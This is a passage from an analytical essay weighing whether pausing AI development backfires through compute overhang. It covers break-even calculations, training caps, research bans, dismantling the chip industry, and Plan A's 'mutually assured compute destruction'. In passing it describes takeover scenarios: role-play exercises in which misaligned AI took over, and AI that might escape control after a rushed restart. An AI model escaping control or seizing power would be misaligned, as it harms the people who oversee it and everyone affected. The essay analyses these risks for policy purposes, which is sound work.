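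Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), objects to picturing a freeze as one long pause followed by a sudden surge. He would have governments apply restraint at every new level of capability and approve the next step once developers met a safety standard. Governments could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. This is a good account of how a freeze should end but a less convincing forecast, since none of the treaties in Finke's survey specified how it would end once it had succeeded.

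Belrose's own scenario limits the size of the jump, because some countries in it stay outside the pause and keep improving AI, only a little more slowly. Companies leaving the pause would be catching up with foreign rivals, so the most capable AI in the world would advance less abruptly than those companies did. The bigger worry in that case is that less careful developers would be ahead.

### Whether developers can use what has built up

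Premise 3 holds for a training cap or for Plan A, but mostly fails if governments stop both chips and research. Belrose wrote in 2023, when most proposals left out hardware. The two chip proposals of 2026 include it.

Even in Belrose's scenario, some of the gain from hardware would arrive before the pause ended. According to the essay, cheaper chips make existing models more capable because it becomes affordable to have a model draft several answers, compare them and check its work. People would see that improvement gradually.

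*Against "argument from overhang risk"* questions whether developers could use up the overhang fast enough for premise 4 to hold. Without a pause, AI might take a couple of years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A jump would leave researchers less time with powerful models only if developers used up the overhang faster than that, in months or perhaps a year.

That doubt looks too optimistic for a training cap, because a country with its chips already in data centres might need only 3.5 to 8 months to finish its first dangerous system. If the chip industry had been dismantled, the country would need more than a decade, and premise 4 would fail.

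### Why time near the danger may be worth more

A freeze can still be worth having even if the first four premises are all true, because the years of delay have some value too. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* therefore starts with a presumption against premise 5. Delay is the direct effect of a pause and overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger should have to show it. The essay also separates the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. Most evidence about overhang supports only the weaker claim.

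The presumption is sensible but not very strong, because there is good reason to think the side effect could be large. Stein-Perlman, of AI Impacts, argues that time is more valuable when AI is close to dangerous capability. Researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are trying to control. Governments may be more ready to act, and steady progress gives regulators and auditors a chance to prepare.

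He does not know how much more valuable that time is. *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, another of his essays, calls the difference in value unclear even for particular goals. It also argues that slowing AI now mostly does not use up the chance to slow it later, because a policy that slowed dangerous AI would make similar policies more likely.

Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, AI alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. Belrose thinks the theories they produced did little good and may have misled the field. Belrose argues that a pause would bring back those conditions, and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

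The comparison is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers in a freeze that began today would be in a far better position than anyone before 2020, because they could study models that already lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under supervision. But part of Belrose's argument applies to any freeze, because researchers still could not check whether their methods worked on stronger models.

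AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument people make against slowing down: if safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, developers should get as close as they can and then stop. Bostrom similarly recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines loosely, and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

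Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause and cause "explosive advances" when it ends, which he considers riskier than steady progress. The world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. He does not estimate how likely any of these harms are. He objects to badly implemented pauses but thinks a well-timed one could be very valuable.

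### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI would normally take two years to pass through the dangerous range. A ten-year freeze begins just before the range and then collapses. Progress then runs at four times its normal speed, so AI passes through the range in six months. The freeze has added ten years before the range and removed 1.5 years inside it. It does more harm than good only if a year inside the range is worth more than about 6.7 years before it (10 ÷ 1.5).

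For a freeze of T years, a range that normally takes D years, and a restart at s times the normal speed, the break-even value is

T / (D × (1 − 1/s))

Fourfold speed is a reasonable guess for the scenario Belrose describes, because sixteen times the compute would make AI-run research about four times faster if Kokotajlo's guess about compute and research speed is right. A faster restart would not change the answer much. A freeze cannot remove more than the two years the range would have taken, so even an instantaneous jump would lower the break-even value only to 5.

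Starting the freeze earlier also lowers the break-even value. If the range were still three years away when the freeze began, fourfold speed would also shorten those three years to nine months. The net gain before the range would be 7.75 years instead of ten, and the break-even value would be about 5.2.

A one-year freeze does much worse. If fourfold speed again cuts the time in the range from two years to six months, the freeze adds one year of delay but removes 1.5 years near the danger. It breaks even if a year near the danger is worth 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, of an ordinary year. The freeze would therefore do harm even if both kinds of year were worth the same.

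This result is strange because AI would reach the end of the range six months sooner than if nobody had paused. Under the catch-up model, progress returns to its old trend but does not overtake it. Fourfold speed would therefore last only four months, long enough to make up the lost year, and the rest of the range would take eight months at the normal pace. The freeze would add one year before the range and remove one year inside it, for a break-even value of 1. To overtake the old trend, developers would need something they would not have had without the freeze, such as much larger budgets from a race between governments that its collapse had set off.

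The table gives the break-even values when progress can catch up with the old trend but not pass it.

| Length of freeze | Restart at twice the normal speed | Restart at four times | Instant catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 30 years | 30 | 20 | 15 |

The overhang argument is strongest against short freezes just before the dangerous range. Nearly everyone in this debate thinks a year near the danger is worth more than an earlier one, and if progress catches up completely, that is enough to make a one-year freeze harmful. For a long freeze to be harmful, a year near the danger would have to be worth many times more than an earlier one.

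### Why the restart speed depends on the freeze

Progress would probably be faster after a ten-year training cap than after a one-year cap, because more chips and methods would be available, though the table treats the length of a freeze and the speed of the restart as separate choices. But each extra year of freeze also adds to the time before AI reaches the range.

A long halt in chip-making would instead slow research after the restart. If the industry restarted with half its old effort, the restart formula implies that research would proceed at 0.71 times its old rate, and crossing the dangerous range would take 2.8 years instead of two. The freeze would have added time both before and inside the range, so overhang could not make the freeze harmful, however valuable late time was.

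*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates overhang into unspent investment, better hardware and better software. The maximum speed of takeoff depends on the size of each and on how quickly developers can use it. The author concludes that if powerful AI is close, pausing software alone can greatly increase that maximum speed. Forethought has the same worry about Plan A.

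### Trying the calculation with Bostrom's numbers

Nobody has measured how much more a year of safety work is worth when it is done close to a catastrophe. Some safety researchers think most early work is worth less than a tenth as much as this later work, although the average gap is smaller because some early work is very good.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives illustrative rates that allow a rough check. In one scenario, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year before AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then falls to 25% for one year, and then returns to 5%.

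Suppose the faster rates begin at the start of the dangerous range and the risk of catastrophe is 50% before any of this work. With no freeze, two years of work inside the range would cut the risk to 25%. After a ten-year freeze and a six-month rush, the risk would be 20%. The rush would remove a year and a half of work but leave the first few months, when researchers learn fastest. After a one-year freeze and full catch-up, the risk would be 27%, slightly higher than with no freeze.

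The result for the ten-year freeze may be too favourable. In Bostrom's model, the rapid early gains come from studying an AGI system before anyone deploys it widely. During a rush, a new system might arrive every few weeks. If researchers got only a quarter of the normal benefit because they passed through the range four times as fast, the ten-year freeze would also end with a risk of 25%, so the delay would not have reduced the risk.

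Safety progress during the freeze matters even more. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year during the freeze, as some of Bostrom's scenarios assume for the years before AGI, the final risk would be about 11% instead of 20%. At 1% a year, it would be 30%. The freeze breaks even at about 2.6% a year, provided that the early gains aren't lost in the rush. On these numbers, the rush adds about five percentage points to the final risk, while a slowdown in safety research from 5% a year to 1% adds about ten. Belrose's warning about poor safety research is therefore a more serious objection to a ten-year freeze than the overhang.

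Whether lowering the risk from 25% to 20% is worth the wait depends on whose interests count. The ten-year freeze delays the end of the range by eight and a half years, so each year of delay removes about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and this other risk, a year of delay has to remove about 0.75 points of AI risk to benefit people alive today, but only about 0.1 points to improve humanity's long-run chances.

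Bostrom's paper deliberately counts only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, so it tends to favour short delays. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission, and would accept a delay of at least a few years. The freeze in the example falls between these two positions.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, all developers are equally careful, but a freeze could change which of them leads. Carlsmith estimates that a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if algorithms kept improving at their old rate, though he expects research to slow during a pause. Belrose adds that the researchers who care least about safety would be the ones to join labs in countries outside the pause.

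A company that has lost its lead also loses the option of slowing down on its own. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. If a freeze erased a six-month lead that a company would have used this way, the time lost inside the range would rise from 1.5 years to two, and the break-even value for a ten-year freeze would fall from 6.7 to 5.

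The tenth year of delay should also count for less than the first, because Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research. He would let researchers keep working on real AI systems during the freeze and use AI to do much of the safety work. A strict research ban could prevent this, making the delay safer but less productive.

Some safety researchers would probably leave during a long freeze, because many work at AI companies and depend on the same funding as everyone else there. Under the formula used earlier for restarting research, losing half of the safety effort would mean that risk falls by about 3.6% a year instead of 5%. That is still above the 2.6% at which the ten-year freeze breaks even, but if Belrose is right that the work would also get worse, a much smaller decline in quality would be enough to bring it below that rate.

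A faster passage could reduce some dangers. If criminals had a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with AI from the dangerous range, spending two years in that range would carry a risk of about 4%, and spending six months about 1%. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth improves humanity's long-run chances of survival by shortening a period of high risk. Speed helps only if the more advanced AI at the end of the range is safe and can protect people against misuse, and rushing makes both less likely.

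There may also be no way to control AI beyond the dangerous range. Extra time inside that range would then not help, and AI would cause a catastrophe with or without the freeze unless governments stopped development for good. A ten-year freeze would still delay the catastrophe by eight and a half years. Researchers might also use that time to find strong evidence that control is impossible, which would give governments a reason to extend the freeze.

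## Freeze designs meant to limit a sudden jump

A government can extend a freeze only while other powers cooperate, so anyone proposing one has to plan for its failure. Most designs hold down the stock of chips, methods, or both to limit what developers could use right after a collapse. Plan A instead lets chips accumulate and tries to make them easy to destroy.

### Lifting the freeze in steps

The February 2026 call for a hardware moratorium relies on lifting the moratorium gradually. Because it works through the supply chain, governments could let fabs make a limited number of AI chips each year and slowly raise the limit. Methods that need bigger machines would then come into use a few at a time.

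Lifting a freeze gradually helps with a planned ending but does almost nothing about a collapse. It doesn't reduce the stock of chips or ideas while the freeze is in force, and it requires someone to enforce the remaining limits after each step, which nobody can do once the freeze has collapsed. A country with enough chips to exceed its training cap a thousandfold could then do so regardless of the treaty's schedule. If governments had already raised the cap tenfold, the country could exceed the new cap by only a hundredfold, but governments would have had to allow those larger runs while the treaty still held.

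A schedule for lifting the freeze matters less for a hardware moratorium than for a training cap, because idle fabs would take time to restart and would then deliver new chips in batches.

### Training limits that fall

A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models each year as methods improve, so governments could lower the cap over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap has to fall to a third of its previous level each year to hold capability steady. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) in five years, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

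Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a low limit. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach the lowered limit. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

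The limit might not have to fall so fast. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months for small models of a constant size, which implies lowering the limit 25-fold over five years. The limit would then be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, still above the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

A falling limit also makes a collapse more abrupt. Under a fixed limit, developers use better methods as they find them, so a collapse adds only the gains from larger training runs. A falling limit cancels out the gains from better methods, so a collapse releases those as well. In the five-year example, the best model a country could quickly train would have 243,000 times the effective compute of the best permitted model, compared with 1,000 times under the fixed limit. The country could train the same model in both cases, but under the falling limit the world would have had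 no experience with the intermediate models that a fixed limit would have allowed.

So a falling limit makes most sense alongside a ban on research. If the ban worked perfectly, the limit would not need to fall. Lowering it helps protect against research that continues despite the ban.

### A research ban that leaves chips in place

The MIRI draft combines a training limit with such a ban, partly because of steady progress and partly because Scher and colleagues worry about sudden discoveries. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance like that could undermine a chip limit with little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

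They think governments could enforce the ban partly because so few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

If the ban held, there would be no new, better methods to use after a collapse, but the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues describe keeping the chips, despite the short breakout time, as a balance between effectiveness and what governments might agree to.

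That trade-off is reasonable, but it gives up the protection of physical delay and leaves other governments only months to notice a breakout, agree on a response and act.

The draft also depends on starting before AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems could offset the hardware limits by finding more efficient methods. Existing models already do a substantial share of that research at Anthropic, so a freeze that began now might have to restrict how people use them as well as how companies train new ones.

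### Dismantling as a safeguard

Dismantling the chip industry provides the physical delay that the MIRI draft gives up, since a breakout might take 11 to 16 years.

A planned restart would take about as long. If five years into the freeze researchers worked out how to make AI safe, the world would still wait more than a decade for enough chips to use what they had learned. In the meantime, people would lose most of today's AI services, and safety researchers would lose most of the machines they need for experiments.

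Hidden chips would also matter more after a dismantling. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Under Plan A, the world's stock would grow 100-fold by 2033, so the missing 1.5% would shrink to about 0.015% of the total. After a dismantling, those missing chips would be nearly all the AI chips on Earth. A secret project with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a little under ten months.

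In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that under Plan A, the open projects could speed up to stay ahead of a suspected secret one. If the world had stopped completely, there would be no project to speed up.

There are some good reasons to worry less about hidden chips. They wear out, and well under half might still work after a decade. Running 100,000 of them takes roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal in a world with few data centres. A powerful AI run in secret would also probably still need factories and robots to turn its intelligence into military power. Other countries could see and attack those, but that would help little if the AI could do enough damage through computers alone.

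### How Plan A would destroy new compute

Plan A, by Kokotajlo's team, tries to keep the benefits of growing compute without leaving all of that compute to the winner of a race. It therefore proposes that each power be able to destroy the compute the other built after the deal, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo suggests two methods and would use both. In the first, new chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from the rival country, so America and China could each switch off the other's new chips by ceasing to send it. But engineers might find a way around the switch. The second method is cruder and harder to cheat. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, China would move to seize the data centres in Mongolia and America those in Canada, and the staff inside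 would presumably wreck the chips to stop the other side from using them.

Either way, the chips would be gone without either side having to fire missiles at the other's home territory. Kokotajlo is open to other host countries, and he expects that several would volunteer in return for money, part ownership or influence over how AI develops. Hosting would also give these countries the power to destroy the data centres, which he thinks could complicate the negotiations.

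According to Forethought, each country would keep its old chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, so that it still held as much compute as it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, the world would return to roughly its 2030 level of compute.

Governments would have to destroy almost all of the new compute to achieve that. By 2033 the world would have 100 times as much compute as before the deal. If governments destroyed 99% of the new compute, about twice the old amount would remain, and at the AI Futures Project's rate an intelligence explosion that once took a year would take a little over seven months. If they destroyed only 90%, it would take about ten weeks. By 2040, destroying 99% would still leave about 100 times the old amount. The explosion would then take around two weeks, the same as if the deal had collapsed in 2033 with no compute destroyed.

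Governments would also have to destroy the chip factories. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* uses a model to estimate how far military strikes on compute would set back either country. In the model, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI compute has little effect, because new chips soon replace the lost ones. Attacking the chip supply chain causes almost ten times as much delay at its peak. A government can offset much of this delay by giving most of its surviving chips to its leading lab. Overall, the author estimates that strikes would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. The model covers attacks on an industry like today's, not an arrangement agreed in advance, but chips would be at least as easy to replace in Plan A's much richer world.

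Plan A therefore puts new fabs and robots in special zones that the rival power could easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

### Objections and replies

Forethought's biggest doubt is whether leaders would punish a violation. If America broke the deal, China could destroy America's new data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack, but here it would discourage the punishment. China would also fall further behind in compute. Under Plan A, it would have a little over half as much compute as America by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both were reduced to cold storage.

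Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be huge and thinks it should be, because otherwise governments might threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He also concedes that leaders might be "too chicken" to act if safety research had gone fairly well and the danger seemed modest. America could then go ahead despite the threat. He thinks even that would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several slower years to study the problem. This is a fair reply if the danger really is modest, but if leaders have misjudged it, the world would face the fast explosion that the destruction was supposed to prevent. Kokotajlo says his team worries most about regulators making this kind of bad judgement.

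A false alarm would be the opposite mistake. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the start of an intelligence explosion would not be as clear as a missile launch on radar. The decision might depend on a panel of experts who disagreed. Plan A calls for publishing logs of research at the big data centres as it happens, so that rival companies and outside scientists can examine it. That should prevent some misunderstandings, but a president would still have to decide how much risk justifies wrecking the world economy.

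Efforts to prevent hesitation in enforcing a treaty could make false alarms more dangerous. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres after a violation without human approval. If such a system had even a 1% chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over a decade would be almost 10%.

The arrangement might also tempt a country to strike first. In the forum critique's scenario, China depends less on AI chips than America does, and triggers the destruction to gain an economic advantage. But if Forethought's figures are right, China would lose ground in AI, so the temptation depends on whether its leaders value the economic gain more than their position in AI. Forethought is more worried about a country that disables the verification system, secretly starts an intelligence explosion, and prepares to destroy its rival's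 data centres as soon as anyone notices. A government that feared this might decide to cheat before its rival did. Forethought would reduce the danger by keeping each country's military away from its own data centres, so that troops could not defend them.

Even without a freeze, the race to develop AI gives countries more reason to attack a competitor's AI infrastructure, according to *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence. The risk of attack under Plan A should therefore be compared with the risk in an unrestricted race. Plan A might do better, though the forum critique notes that it has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other over a new training method until both agree to ban it. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated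 adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but thought that even this loose arrangement was better than no deal.

Neither side could destroy what it had learned. A country expecting to lose its data centres could first copy its models and algorithms elsewhere. If methods had become ten times as efficient since the deal, its old chips would do the work of ten times as many. Kokotajlo argues for Plan A on the grounds that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, so it is safer to let chips multiply and hold algorithms back. That is a good reason to prefer growth in chips to growth in software. But Plan A also lets researchers study new algorithms and publish them, so a collapse would return the world to the chips of 2030 while leaving it with everything researchers had learned since.

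### Freezing chips and advancing software slowly

Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, in which governments ban new fabs and data centres and let capability rise slowly through better software. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, since after a collapse companies would still have to build the machines they would already have under Plan A.

Starting with software would also make it easier to change course, because governments could allow more chips later. If they started with chips, switching would mean destroying extremely valuable property, and the owners would fight it. In the AI Futures Project's online launch discussion, one commenter thought a similar plan could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

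The drawback is that new methods leak, so a secret project could use them. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale or on special hardware. It would also be harder to switch to safer AI that needs more compute. Kokotajlo expects that if a safer kind of AI needed ten times as much compute, a year or two of growth would supply it under Plan A, but with a fixed stock of chips the switch would slow AI work tenfold. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of the present kind to defeat existing safety methods.

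### Moving compute out of research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a smaller measure that could begin without destruction or a treaty. AI companies would publish how they use their compute and let independent auditors check the figures. From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training more capable models. The rest could go to serving customers, monitoring for misuse and safety research.

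Larsen and Dean illustrate a similar shift with a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year is enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

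A company could probably reverse the change in days, or about a month if it had to rewire data centres for large training runs. Going from 15% back to 64% would give its researchers 4.3 times as much compute. Research would then go two to three times faster, by Kokotajlo's guess and the AI Futures Project's higher estimate. The main obstacle would be customers, who in the illustrated case would lose nearly two-thirds of the compute that served them. Lost revenue and broken contracts might deter a company acting alone, but they would hardly stop a government that believed it was in a race.

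Because the limit is a share of total compute, research compute would keep growing as the company bought chips, and the jump would at least stay about the same size however long the policy lasted. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. If that cap were a fixed quantity and the company's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the amount it could suddenly move into research would be about 18 times larger after three years. The fixed cap would slow research more, but it would also allow a larger jump when it ended.

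Another option, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would let companies automate their research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could reverse this in an afternoon by giving its researchers the newest model, but the immediate gain would be limited to about nine months of model improvement.

How people use the delay may matter more than how fast they can reverse it. Kokotajlo's team has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with America and China wanting a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These outcomes are weak evidence because the players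 chose them, but a crude limit could plausibly fail this way.

### Staying ready to restart

Each design requires a decision about how ready to keep factories and laboratories. A country that can restart quickly gives its rivals less reason to cheat, since it could catch up with and overtake a secret project, as the paused leader does in one of Gan's examples. Readiness also makes a planned restart cheaper and safer because experienced people remain to run it, but a cheating government can use the same factories and people.

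Suppose one side cheats, inspectors discover it after six months, and both sides need the same time to build a dangerous system. If the honest side responds by racing, it finishes six months behind, whether building the system takes one year or ten. Keeping both sides further from being able to build one gives everyone more time to stop the cheater by negotiation, sanctions or force.

| What the freeze leaves working | Breakout time | Time left after discovery at six months |
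|---|---|---|
| AI chips in data centres | 3.5 to 8 months | None to 2 months |
| Fabs and suppliers, but no AI chips | 1.5 to 2.5 years | 1 to 2 years |
| None of these | 11 to 16 years | 10.5 to 15.5 years |

Someone who mainly fears domination by a rival may reasonably prefer the first row, where no country can get far ahead unless it cheats undetected. Someone who thinks any rushed system could escape control should prefer the lower rows, because winning the race would not help. Readiness may also fade without anyone deciding to end it, as America's readiness for atmospheric nuclear tests did within about 12 years.

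As a compromise, governments could scrap AI chips and leading-edge fabs but pay engineers at the toolmakers and chip companies to work on small, monitored pilot lines. If this kept the toolmakers in working order, a country would still have to build fabs and raise their yields, so breakout might take roughly four to seven years instead of 11 to 16. A planned restart would be faster by about the same amount. Inspectors would have to watch the pilot lines closely, because a cheating government would try to hire their engineers first.
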